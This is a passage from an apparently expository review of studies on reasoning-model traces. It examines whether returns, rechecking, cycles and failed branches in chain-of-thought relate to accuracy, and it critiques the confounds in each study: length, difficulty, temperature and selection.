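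The 1.5B and 7B models started from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba specialized for mathematics, while the 14B and 32B models started from the general version. Any difference between the two smaller models and the two larger ones could therefore come from their starting models rather than their size.

All four models were also distilled from R1. A larger model can probably imitate R1 more closely, including its frequent rechecking. If so, the extra cycles at 32B would show that larger models copy R1 better, which doesn't imply that larger models in general return more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a counterexample to the general claim, at least on easier problems. It's much larger than any of the four, but in Marjanović and colleagues' comparison it solved MATH500 problems without R1's repeated reconstructions.

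The correlation with accuracy is no stronger. Larger models tend to have learned more mathematics and make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so the 32B model would probably have been the most accurate even if it had never gone back. Anything else that increases with size across these four models would also correlate with accuracy.

### How many cycles to expect by chance

The calculation below, which isn't from *Topology of Reasoning*, estimates how often a trace of a given length would contain a cycle if its path moved at random among the 200 nodes.

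Suppose that every node is equally likely. Once neighboring duplicates are merged, each step moves to one of the 199 other nodes. The second step always reaches a new node. By step $k$, a path with no cycle so far has visited $k-1$ nodes, one of which is the node it's leaving. That leaves $k-2$ nodes, out of 199, that would complete a cycle. The chance of at least one cycle in $n$ steps is therefore

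$$P(n) = 1 - \prod_{k=3}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{k-2}{199}\right)$$

| Steps in the trace | Chance of at least one cycle |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 17 | 46% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.8% |

A trace needs surprisingly few steps before two of them are likely to match, because the number of pairs that could match grows much faster than the number of steps. This is nearly the same problem as asking how many people must be in a room before two of them are likely to share a birthday.

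A real trace would have more chance repeats than this if it visits some nodes more often than others, and fewer if the solution keeps moving on to new kinds of step. The figures are only a rough baseline, but they're high enough to cast doubt on two of the paper's three comparisons.

Longer traces would have higher detection ratios even if models wandered at random, which affects two comparisons. The first is between base and reasoning models. If a base model solved a GSM8K problem in ten lines and a reasoning model took fifty, random wandering would give them detection ratios of 17% and 99.8%. The second is between easy and hard problems, since harder problems usually take more lines. R1's AIME traces average 9,980 tokens per question. Even if their lines averaged 100 tokens, which would be long, a typical trace would have about 100 lines, and a cycle would be practically certain. We would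 therefore expect a detection ratio close to 100% on AIME from any model that writes traces as long as R1's.

The cycle count has the same problem. If multiplications made up 5% of the lines, a trace of 120 lines would visit the multiplication node about six times and have a cycle count of about five. With 200 equally likely nodes, a random path would reach the same count in roughly 300 steps. So an average of five cycles doesn't show that a model returns to earlier steps, unless its traces are short.

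The order of the lines hardly affects the cycle count. Shuffling a trace would change its count only where lines from the same cluster became neighbors or stopped being neighbors. The shuffled trace would make no sense and contain no returns to earlier ideas, but its count would be almost the same as the original's. The count mostly depends on how many lines the trace has and how many of them belong to the most common cluster.

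A good control would cut all the traces to the same number of lines before counting. *Topology of Reasoning* varied the number of clusters, but that does not replace this control, because random paths would also have more cycles with fewer clusters. A random path of 17 steps has a 46% chance of containing a cycle with 200 clusters, 72% with 100 and 94% with 50.

It's less clear that length explains the difference between model sizes. Larger models loop verbatim less often in some model families, so the smallest models may write some of the longest traces. Looping can also distort the cycle count in either direction. Repeating the same three lines a hundred times gives a count of 99 if the lines fall in three different clusters, while repeating a single line a hundred times gives zero. The higher count at 32B could therefore be partly real, but testing this would require comparing traces of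 equal length.

### What the training experiment measured

In one experiment, *Topology of Reasoning* trained a model instead of only comparing existing ones. It used s1, a small collection of problems with reasoning traces, and then an improved version, s1-v1.1. The improved data gave higher accuracy and a larger diameter.

This experiment doesn't show whether better training data leads to more returns, because it tracked only the diameter. The paper's appendix does count cycles for s1, but in a separate test where a model worked on problems from s1 and from LIMO, another small training collection, without training on either. The s1 problems produced more cycles, perhaps because they're harder or take longer to solve. This test doesn't show what a model learns from them.

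### Forty-eight models on AIME 2026

A much larger comparison seems to suggest the opposite. In *Reasoning is topologically simple*, Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026) studied 48 open-weight models on the thirty problems of AIME 2026. They measured how each model's traces combine words and compared this with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. More capable models tended to produce traces with a simpler structure.

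The structure consists of words that appear in the same sentence. Kapulkin and Kershaw start by removing very common words, then link every pair of the remaining words that share a sentence. They give a short example:

1. The first sentence squares an odd integer, so it links "square" and "odd".
2. The second is about the remainder when a square is divided by four, so it links "square" and "remainder".
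3. The third is about the remainder of an odd number, so it links "odd" and "remainder".
4. The fourth concludes that an odd square has remainder 1, and contains all three words.

After the third sentence, each pair of the three words has appeared together, but no sentence has used all three. The words form the outline of a triangle, and the gap inside it is called a *hole*. The fourth sentence fills the hole by using all three words together. Larger rings of words can also form holes, which close once later sentences fill in the area inside the ring.

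If a hole opens at sentence $i$ and closes at sentence $j$, it lasts $j-i$ sentences. The *total persistence* $T$ is the sum over all the holes in the text:

$$T = \sum_{\text{holes}} (j - i)$$

The example has one hole, which lasts from sentence 3 to sentence 4, so $T = 1$. To allow for vocabulary and length, Kapulkin and Kershaw divide $T$ by its average over 200 versions of the text with the words shuffled among the sentences. A score below 1 means the real text has fewer or shorter-lived holes than the shuffled versions. They expected good reasoning to score low because it brings ideas together, whereas a story can include many things without ever combining them. Their comparison of older books fits this expectation, with a median score of 0.54 for mathematics and 0.87 for short stories.

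Across the 48 models, this score showed a moderate tendency to fall as capability rose, with many exceptions. The Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was −0.444 ($p = 0.0008$). Kapulkin and Kershaw also compared pairs of models from the same lab, which reduces the effect of differences in style between labs. The stronger model had the simpler structure in 69% of the 196 pairs.

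This doesn't contradict the finding that larger models have more cycles, because a hole isn't a return. The hole in the example opened while the argument was moving forward, with no step repeated. If the model then wrote "wait" and repeated the second sentence, it would return without adding links or opening a new hole. A return could also close a hole, if the model went back to three ideas it had discussed in pairs and combined them in one sentence. A model could therefore return more often than another and still have a simpler structure.

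The comparison also leaves out most of the text where returns would be likely. Kapulkin and Kershaw kept only the first 100 sentences of each trace, because a longer trace has more words and its holes can stay open longer. For example, a hole that opens at sentence 10 and never closes adds 91 to the total in a 100-sentence trace and 991 in a 1,000-sentence trace. This is a sensible control, which *Topology of Reasoning* lacks. But R1 does most of its reconsidering after its first full attempt, so the first 100 sentences of a long trace may include little of it.

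They also discarded traces with fewer than 100 sentences, so some models had fewer than thirty usable traces. If a strong model solved the easier problems in fewer than 100 sentences, its median would come mostly from the harder ones. This makes the models' scores less comparable, since they may be based on different problems.

A simpler structure may not mean better reasoning. Kapulkin and Kershaw acknowledge that vocabulary and writing style could explain part of their results. In another experiment, they compared 135 of OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers with papers by people in the same fields, and the human paper had the simpler structure in 93% of the pairs. OpenAI's collection presents solutions to open problems, so its more complex structure can hardly mean that the mathematics is poor. The human papers came from top journals and were probably just easier to follow. The correlation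 across the 48 models could likewise come from stronger models writing more clearly.

### Holes and cycles in the meaning of the steps

Researchers have also looked for returns by comparing the meanings of sentences in a trace, using an embedding model that places sentences with similar meanings at nearby points. *The Shape of Reasoning* (Tan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,440 traces, one from each of eight open-weight models for each of the 180 AIME problems from 2020 to 2025. The models included Qwen3, distilled versions of R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

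Tan and colleagues scored each trace by how well its steps matched an expert's written solution, rather than by whether its answer was right. They used a method that biologists developed for comparing genetic sequences. This lets them assess the working as well as the answer, but a correct solution by an unusual method could score badly.

They then tested how well the graph measures from *Topology of Reasoning* predicted these scores. On average, these measures explained only 6.4% of the variation in scores within a model. Traces with at least one cycle matched the expert solutions slightly less well, scoring 0.022 lower when the average score was about 0.43. The number of cycles made no detectable difference.

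This is probably another effect of length rather than evidence that returns are slightly harmful. Tan and colleagues sorted the steps of each trace into clusters separately, instead of pooling the steps from a whole test set, and their code allows up to 200 clusters for a trace but never more clusters than steps. A trace of 150 steps therefore gets 150 clusters, normally one per step, and can hardly contain a cycle unless it repeats a sentence exactly. A trace of 201 steps must use at least one cluster more than once. Their test for a cycle is thus close to a test for whether the trace has more than 200 steps.

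Tan and colleagues got better predictions from measures of the overall shape of the points than from graph measures. The shape measures explained 23.6% of the variation, partly because there were many more of them. After adjusting for the number of measures, shape explained 11.2% and the graph explained 3.2%.

Some of these measures describe holes in the arrangement of points, rather than holes between words. If we connect every pair of points within a certain distance and gradually increase that distance, points that form a ring connect around the outside first. This leaves a hole in the middle, which closes once the distance is large enough to connect across it. Tan and colleagues conclude that good traces make short, varied checks and avoid "late, large-scale detours". But "late" refers to the distance at which a hole appears, not to when the model takes a detour in the trace. The measures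 don't depend on the order of the sentences, and Tan and colleagues warn that a hole needn't correspond to a real detour.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, used similar holes, which they call loops, but found that they went with higher accuracy. They tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which don't write long reasoning traces of the kind R1 does. They used three prompting methods. In a chain, the model writes one line of steps. In a tree, it tries several branches and chooses among them. In a graph, it can also merge branches. These were the results for GPT-4o-mini on MATH:

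| Method | Accuracy | Average number of holes |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 47.5% | 0.12 |
| Tree | 61.7% | 0.25 |
| Graph | 65.7% | 0.56 |

The holes probably didn't cause the improvement. The tree and graph methods make the model explore alternatives, which could both raise accuracy and create holes. Li and colleagues also found that holes predicted accuracy less well than the number of tokens or the time taken. More holes didn't always accompany higher accuracy, either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-3.5-turbo had about ten times as many holes with the graph method as with the chain (0.357 against 0.035), but its accuracy was slightly lower (52.9% against 54.5%).

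Li and colleagues then looked only at the path that led to the final answer, leaving out the branches the model had explored and dropped. On this path, the correlation reversed, and more holes were associated with lower accuracy. They conclude that good reasoning explores broadly "early on (allowing loops)" and closes the loops later.

The experiment compared everything the model explored ("early") with the part that remained in the final path ("later"). Even if the result holds for reasoning models, it doesn't show that returns are useful near the start of a trace and a bad sign near the end. The final path would usually have fewer holes anyway, because it contains fewer steps. Difficulty could also explain the reversed correlation, since harder problems tend to need longer paths and the model is more likely to get them wrong. To test whether the timing of returns matters, researchers would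 have to record where each return occurs and compare traces of the same problem.

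## On the same problem, do traces with more returns do worse?

Traces with more returns do worse for most of the reasoning models that researchers have tested, at least on hard mathematics. When a model attempts the same problem many times, the attempts that spend a larger share of their text on review tend to be wrong more often. Feng and colleagues provide the main evidence, from ten models. It's much less clear that the returns cause the wrong answers, because a model that has made a mistake has more reason to go back.

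### Taking difficulty out of the comparison

Because hard problems lead to both more returns and more wrong answers, comparing traces of different problems can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem four times each:

| Problem | Returns | Correct (1) or wrong (0) | Returns minus problem's average | Correctness minus problem's average |
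|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Easy | 3 | 1 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Hard | 7 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Hard | 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Hard | 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Hard | 9 | 1 | +1 | +0.75 |

On both problems, the trace with the fewest returns is wrong and the trace with the most is correct. Subtracting each problem's average removes the difference between the problems, and the correlation between the last two columns is then +0.82. Returning looks harmful only when the problems are pooled. Over all eight traces, the correct ones average 4 returns and the wrong ones 6, and the correlation between returns and correctness is −0.32.

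Some published comparisons pool traces from different problems. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's wrong traces on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024 appeared to have a higher 5-gram repetition rate than its correct ones. But they also found more repetition on harder problems, which could explain the difference on its own. For GSM8K and MATH500 they had only one trace per problem, so they couldn't compare traces of the same problem. *TRACES* (2026), which has the same weakness, reports more loops in wrong traces on MATH500, using a count based on steps that restate the problem and steps that check it.

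*AbductionBench* (2026) tested eight models on abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some evidence. It compared correct and wrong traces within each dataset and found that backtracking around the middle of a trace was more common in the wrong ones. This comparison only partly controls for difficulty, because each dataset contains easier and harder problems, so difficulty could explain some of the difference too.

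### Sixteen attempts at every question

Feng and colleagues tested ten models on 300 HARP mathematics problems, fifty from each of the six difficulty levels, and all 198 GPQA-Diamond science questions. Each model wrote sixteen traces per question, or about 4,800 in mathematics and 3,200 in science. The models were R1 and two of its distilled versions, three sizes of Qwen3, both sizes of gpt-oss, xAI's Grok 3 mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

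For each trace, they recorded its length, its review ratio (the share of characters spent checking, restating or undoing earlier material) and its failed-step fraction (the share of steps on abandoned lines of attack). They then subtracted the question's average, as in the invented example. If $m_{q,t}$ is the measure for trace $t$ of question $q$, and $y_{q,t}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the result is the correlation between

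$$m_{q,t} - \bar m_q \quad\text{and}\quad y_{q,t} - \bar y_q$$

The analysis excludes any question that a model got right all sixteen times or wrong all sixteen times, because such a question doesn't have both correct and wrong traces to compare. The results therefore apply only to problems that a model solves sometimes but not always.

Shorter traces were more often correct for most models, in both mathematics and science. A lower review ratio also went with higher accuracy for most models. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent of the three measures, with a significant negative correlation with accuracy in all ten models on both sets of questions.

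Feng and colleagues repeated the analysis with a regression that gives each question its own baseline $u_q$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m + u_q$$

The two analyses gave the same sign wherever the first had found a significant correlation. This suggests that the direction of the result doesn't depend on the choice of statistic, but the second analysis isn't independent evidence because it uses the same traces.

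In mathematics, the correlations were clearest at the three hardest levels of HARP. Results on easier problems were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better there with longer traces and more review. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the answer to an easy problem in many ways, so the details of the trace matter less. Another possible reason is that errors on easy problems are likely to be arithmetic slips, which a second look can catch, whereas on a hard problem the model may have no working method and can go back many times without getting any closer.

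They also tried finer measures of review, which mostly didn't help predict accuracy. Accuracy had no consistent relationship with where the review came in a trace or with its stated motivation. They scored motivation by whether the model gave a concrete reason for a check, such as two results that disagreed, or only something like "to be safe". The motivation result is a little surprising, because one would expect checks with a concrete reason to be more useful. It could mean that the reasons a model writes down have little to do with whether it needs the check.

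Feng and colleagues also compared the ten models with each other and found no consistent relationship between a model's average review ratio and its accuracy. This comparison therefore supports neither the hypothesis that better models return more often nor the opposite. Models differ so much in writing style that a high ratio can simply mean that a model often checks answers that are already correct.

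### The exception, and a possible problem with temperature

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception in mathematics, where its traces with a higher review ratio were more often correct. But like the other models, it did better when it abandoned fewer steps. Perhaps more of Claude's review consists of successful checks and less comes from failed attempts, but these correlations can't show that.

Differences in sampling temperature could also create a negative correlation between review and accuracy in every model except Claude. Feng and colleagues sampled traces from the other nine models at four temperatures (0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), but Claude only allowed 1.0. If a higher temperature makes a model both review more and make more mistakes, its traces with more review would tend to be wrong more often, even on the same question. Subtracting the question's average wouldn't remove this effect.

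This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Claude's failed-step fraction followed the same pattern as other models'. Claude could also have learned to check its work better. Comparing only traces generated at the same temperature would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Bad luck early in an attempt

Traces of the same problem are equal in difficulty, but some start with a better method than others. A trace that starts with a working method may need little review. If the first method leads nowhere, the model has to go back and may never find the right approach. The bad start would then explain both the extra returns and the wrong answer.

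*AbductionBench* has some evidence that trouble comes before the returns. Unresolved contradictions were more common in wrong traces from the first steps, before the model had settled on any explanation, while the extra backtracking appeared only around the middle. The models and type of problem were different from Feng and colleagues', so this doesn't settle what happened in their data, but we would expect this order if returns are mostly a response to trouble.

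The failed-step fraction is especially open to this objection. If a model tries five methods, none of which works, and then guesses, most of its steps count as failed, whereas almost none do if it finds a good method immediately. The fraction may predict accuracy so well because it largely reflects whether the model found a method that worked.

Feng and colleagues also counted the steps on the shortest route from the problem to the answer in each trace's graph, and the results fit this reading. For nearly all the models, mathematics traces with a *longer* shortest route were more often correct, even though traces that were longer overall were less often correct. So a long trace is a bad sign only if it contains a lot of material that doesn't lead to the answer.

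### Choosing one trace out of 64

Feng and colleagues ran two further tests of whether failed steps cause wrong answers. In the first, each model wrote 64 traces for every AIME 2025 problem. The researchers then picked one trace per problem by a fixed rule and checked its answer. The four rules were to pick the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction, the shortest trace, the trace with the lowest review ratio (the highest for Claude), or a random trace.

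Choosing by failed-step fraction worked best, raising accuracy for every model by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over random choice. Choosing by length or review ratio helped most models, although length failed for gpt-oss-120b. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled the steps without seeing the correct answers, and it was the weakest of the models at these problems, so the gains probably didn't come only from having a stronger model grade the answers.

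AIME 2025 has only thirty problems, so a gain of 5 to 13 points is about 1.5 to 4 extra problems. The error bars come from redrawing the 64 traces for each problem, so they don't account for how the result might change with different problems. The failed-step fraction also gave significant gains for every model on GPQA-Diamond, which has more than six times as many questions.

Feng and colleagues repeated the test on 180 hard problems from HARP that they hadn't used before. Accuracy improved as expected for Claude, Grok and R1, but Qwen's fell to zero when they chose the shortest trace or the one with the least review. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training. That doesn't explain the result very well, because a model that had memorized the answers should produce short traces that are correct. Broken output seems at least as likely, since they picked the most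 extreme of 64 traces, and one empty or cut-off trace per problem would be enough to ruin the score.

More importantly, reranking doesn't show that failed steps cause wrong answers. The rule selects among finished traces without changing them, so the test doesn't measure the effect of adding or removing failed steps. A rule that rejected every trace containing the words "I give up" would probably raise accuracy too, even though those words don't cause wrong answers. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the reranking results as causal evidence, and the abstract of the version published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still presents reranking as a test of causality. The results do show that the failed-step fraction is a useful signal for choosing among finished traces.

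### Deleting the failed attempts

The second test did change the traces. Feng and colleagues took 80 of R1's traces on HARP and 160 of gpt-oss-120b's, all with wrong final answers. For each, Claude identified where a failed branch (an attempt that the model later abandoned) began and ended. They then prepared three partial traces:

1. The *original* ran from the start of the trace to the end of the failed branch.
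2. The *reduced* version stopped just before the failed branch began.
3. The *summary* version replaced the failed branch with a short description of it.

They did this separately for the first and the last failed branch in each trace. The model continued each partial trace eight times, making 11,520 continuations in all. The table gives the percentage that reached the correct answer:

| Model | Failed branch | Original | Reduced | With summary |
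|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. For R1, the summary did nearly as well as deletion, so the harm seems to have come mainly from having the whole attempt in the text rather than from a mention that it had failed. But for gpt-oss-120b's first failed branch, even a short summary removed most of the gain from deletion.

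Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch biases what the model writes afterward, even once it has backtracked. This is quite plausible, because a model chooses each new token based on everything it has written so far. But choosing only traces that ended wrong would produce some improvement even without this bias.

To see why, let $V(p)$ be the chance that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from a partial trace $p$. If the model extends $p$ by some fixed number of tokens to make a longer partial trace $p'$, then

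$$V(p) = \mathbb{E}\,[V(p')]$$

The chance of success before the extension is the average of the chances after it. Some extensions make success more likely and others less likely, but these changes cancel out over all of the model's attempts. They don't cancel out if we keep only the failed attempts.

For example, suppose a model has a 30% chance of success at some point in a trace. Half the time, it then writes something that raises the chance to 50%, and half the time something that lowers it to 10%. Out of 100 attempts, we would expect 25 failures in the first group and 45 in the second. If we continue all 70 failed attempts from after this passage, the success rate is

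$$\frac{25 \times 0.5 + 45 \times 0.1}{70} \approx 24\%$$

If we delete the passage and continue from before it, the rate is 30%. Deletion gains nearly six points here, although the passage made no difference on average before we picked out the failures. The gains in the experiment were larger, but the numbers in this example are invented, so they don't show how much of the real gain came from selection. Useful controls would be to make the same edit in traces that ended correctly, and to delete equally long passages that Claude had not labeled as failed from the wrong traces.

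The result is also hard to apply to returns because the experiment compares having a mistake to recover from with not having one, rather than going back with carrying on. In the original version, the partial trace ends with the failed branch, so the model has to notice the problem and go back. In the reduced version, the researchers have already removed the mistake, which the model can't do for itself.

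In the invented trace about Ana's pens, the failed branch was harmful, but the return that ended it saved the answer. In lines 3 to 5, the model tried a wrong reading of the question and got 102, and in line 6 it rejected that reading. Deleting lines 3 to 5 would shorten the trace and make line 6 unnecessary. But if the trace ended just before line 6, the model would be left with 102.

Another return in the same trace did harm. The model reopened a question it had already answered correctly, and this began the failed branch. So a return can start a failed branch or end one, and the editing experiment doesn't separate these cases.

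*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses a method that could separate them. It measures a sentence's influence by generating many continuations with and without it and comparing the final answers. In two distilled R1 models, sentences that planned the next step or dealt with uncertainty had more influence than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. This suggests that sentences expressing uncertainty can change the final answer. But the method measures how much the distribution of answers shifts, not whether it shifts toward the correct one.

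### Why the longest traces do badly

Returns make a trace longer, so its length gives some indirect evidence about them. Marjanović and colleagues had R1 write fifty traces for each AIME 2024 problem, at temperature 1.0 and with a limit of 32,000 tokens. They scaled each problem's trace lengths from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, divided the traces into five groups by length, and averaged each group's accuracy over the thirty problems. Accuracy rose with length at first, then fell.

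The same pattern appeared when R1 multiplied large numbers without a calculator. It always succeeded when the numbers had up to six digits and almost always failed when they had more than twelve. With seven to eleven digits, accuracy rose and then fell as the traces got longer.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports something similar for questions that a model can solve only some of the time. It standardized each trace's length using the mean and standard deviation of the correct traces for the same question. Accuracy peaked for traces close to that mean length or slightly shorter. Length made little difference on questions that the model nearly always got right or wrong.

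The scaling probably exaggerates this peak. If a question has only two correct traces, both are the same distance from their mean, at most about one standard deviation, while the wrong traces can be any distance away. This makes extreme lengths look worse than they are. The pattern in R1 doesn't depend on this kind of scaling, but it may also be flawed, because any trace that reached the token limit before giving an answer would count as both very long and wrong.

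Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why very long traces fail. R1 may start on a wrong approach and keep trying until it gives up. Or it may find the correct answer, wrongly reject it during a check, and end with a different one. Going back caused the failure only in the second case. They print an example of each case but don't say how common either is.

Long traces can also do badly without the rechecking typical of R1. Qwen3 showed the same rise and fall on AIME 2024, and so did gpt-oss-120b, which had written no reconstructions on MATH500. It may have written some on AIME, but the similar curves suggest that an unusually long trace is often just a sign that the attempt isn't going well.

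Marjanović and colleagues also warn against reading the curves as evidence that models should get less time to reason. The curves compare attempts at the same problem, and the best trace length for one problem can be far too short for a harder one.

### Repetition in traces of the same length

Long traces may do worse for many reasons, so a comparison of traces with more and fewer returns should account for length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) did this on two sets of reasoning tasks, also controlling for the model and the individual problem. The density of self-corrections didn't differ significantly between correct and wrong attempts on either set. The 5-gram repetition rate was clearly higher in wrong attempts on one set. On the other, it was lower, but not significantly.

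In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve three kinds of puzzle: logic grids, the 24 Game (combining numbers to make 24) and planning problems. A program can check whether an approach to one of these puzzles could still lead to a solution, so the researchers could tell whether the model had abandoned a good approach or a bad one.

For each type of behavior, they calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a wrong answer in traces with and without the behavior, among traces of the same length on the same kind of puzzle. A ratio of 1 means the odds were the same, and a ratio of 2 means they were twice as high in traces with the behavior.

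| Behavior in the trace | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Works out a result it already had | 0.98 |
| Rechecks a result although nothing has changed | 0.37 |
| Goes back to an idea it had rejected | 0.66 |
| Sets itself the same subgoal again without progress | 1.28 |
| Abandons an idea that could still have worked | 1.07 |
| Draws a conclusion that its earlier results don't allow | 2.90 |

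Most kinds of repetition were either barely linked to wrong answers or linked to fewer of them. Invalid conclusions were a much bigger problem, and the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of them.

The low ratio for rechecking doesn't mean that rechecking prevented errors. A repeated check changed the model's verdict less than 5% of the time, so it can hardly have prevented many. The traces were of the same length and type, but they weren't all attempts at the same puzzle. The model may have had more time for rechecking on easier puzzles, which it was likely to get right anyway.

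Traces that went back to a rejected idea were more likely to run out of tokens before giving an answer (odds ratio 1.42), and in most cases the idea really was a dead end.

Li, Wang and colleagues also looked at words such as "alternatively", which some researchers use to detect when a model changes its approach too soon. Half of the switches these words flagged abandoned an approach that couldn't have worked. Discouraging the model from using such words would therefore suppress good decisions as often as bad ones.

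These results seem to conflict with Feng and colleagues', but the studies differ in several ways. Feng and colleagues tested the review ratio and length separately, so their correlation for review may arise partly because traces with more review are longer. However, if pointless rechecking lengthens a trace until the model loses track or runs out of tokens, comparing only traces of equal length can hide much of that harm. The tasks also differ, and results from small puzzles may not carry over to competition mathematics.

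The timing of returns may also matter. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) labeled the backtracking in 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces on AIME problems. Correct traces often had an isolated correction early on, while wrong traces more often had serious backtracking that continued and came in bursts toward the end.

Late backtracking may not have made these traces wrong. A model tends to stop once it has found a convincing answer, so the traces still changing direction near the end will mostly be those that haven't found one. Feng and colleagues found little or no relationship between accuracy and how early the first failed step came. Bursts of backtracking can still be a useful warning. Rezazadeh and Davoodi used them to decide when to stop an attempt early, and in the early and middle parts of a trace this worked better than stopping at a fixed length.

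### How much of the repetition is useful checking?

A trace can contain both useful checks and wasted effort. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure the proportion of each in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (November 2026). They used GPQA science questions and three fairly small open-weight models: the 7B and 14B distilled versions of R1, and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL.

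They divided each trace into steps and had a language model label how each step depended on earlier ones. They then shortened the trace in two stages. First, they merged steps that repeated the same content. Next, they removed steps that another model, GPT-5 Mini, had judged unnecessary, and looked for the shortest order in which the remaining steps could follow from one another. If $L$ is the original number of steps, $L_{\text{merged}}$ the number after merging and $L_{\text{min}}$ the number at the end, then

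$$\text{checking and exploration} = \frac{L - L_{\text{merged}}}{L}, \qquad \text{inefficiency} = \frac{L_{\text{merged}} - L_{\text{min}}}{L}$$

On average, they counted 6.6% of steps as checking and exploration and 49.0% as inefficiency. Both shares depended heavily on length:

| Traces | Checking and exploration | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 0.0% | 25.1% |
| Middle third | 1.5% | 48.7% |
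| Longest third | 19.2% | 72.6% |
| All | 6.6% | 49.0% |

Banfi and colleagues call the first kind good redundancy and the second kind bad. "Good" is part of the definition, and every repeated step counts as checking or exploration, whether or not it caught a mistake. The numbers therefore can't show that only a small part of what these models repeat or waste is useful checking.

A repeated step could count as good redundancy even if the model was stuck in a loop. This may have happened here, because Banfi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, and Pipis and colleagues found that distilled R1 models often loop at temperature zero. Some of the 19.2% in the longest traces could therefore come from loops. A check that used a new method couldn't count as good redundancy, because it wouldn't repeat an earlier step. It would count as inefficiency if GPT-5 Mini judged it unnecessary because the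 answer didn't change.

The figures for inefficiency also look too high. In the longest traces of the 7B distilled model, the two shares add up to 98.9%, which leaves about one necessary step in every hundred. A graduate-level science question usually needs more than that. Some of the "unnecessary" steps were probably failed attempts, which look unnecessary in hindsight but may have let the model rule out a wrong approach.

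The graphs do contain information about accuracy. Banfi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a trace was correct from the structure of its graph, without seeing the text. When the classifier chose among five traces for each of 600 questions from MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 43.2% to 54.5%. Like Feng and colleagues' reranking, this method helps pick out good traces but doesn't show what made them good. To measure how much checking is useful, researchers would have to record what each check did to the answer.

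## Once a model has an answer, how often does going back correct it?

On hard mathematics problems, going back rarely corrects an answer. Kang and colleagues tracked eight reasoning models after they first reached an answer, and in over 90% of cases the next answer was the same. Going back still raised final accuracy slightly, because the models corrected wrong answers more often than they replaced correct ones with wrong ones. The average gain across the eight models was 0.6 points on AIME 2024 and 2.1 points on AIME 2025.

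### From the first answer to the last

The models had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. The largest was DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Four of the others were distilled models, including Qwen3-8B, and the remaining three, including gpt-oss-20b, had learned through reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 3,427 traces:

- 32 for each problem in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025
- 4 for each of 83 problems from the AMC, the contest that students take to qualify for the AIME
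- 1 for each of 675 problems from Olympiad Bench, a collection of olympiad-level problems
- 1 for each problem in MATH500

Kang and colleagues count the reasoning between two consecutive candidate answers as one reflection. For most models, less than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a correct one.

The percentage of reflections that correct a wrong answer understates how useful going back was, because a single trace can contain many reflections. R1-0528 averaged 6.34 candidate answers per trace on MATH500. Counting each answer after the first as a reflection, that's about 2,670 reflections over the 500 traces. The first answer was correct in 476 traces and the final answer in 492, so at least 16 traces went from wrong to correct. If each of those 16 needed one corrective reflection, 0.6% of all reflections were corrective, yet they fixed two-thirds of the 24 traces that started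 with a wrong answer.

The results on harder problems were much worse. This table averages the eight models' accuracy on each test. The last column divides the gain by the share of first answers that were wrong:

| Test | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 0.6 | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 2.1 | 5% |
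| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 0.6 | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 6.0 | 19% |
| MATH500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 3.8 | 42% |

Some of the gain on Olympiad Bench and MATH500 may come from errors in extracting answers. AIME answers are always whole numbers, but answers on these two tests can be fractions or algebraic expressions, which are harder to extract in the right form. If the extractor recorded a correct first answer in a form that the checking program couldn't match, that answer would count as wrong, and a correct final answer would then count as a repair. The extractor's error rate on the form of answers, about 6%, is large compared with a gain of 3.8 points.

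Over all five tests, Kang and colleagues report that reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. (The token counts in their appendix give a slightly lower range, about 15% to 41%.)

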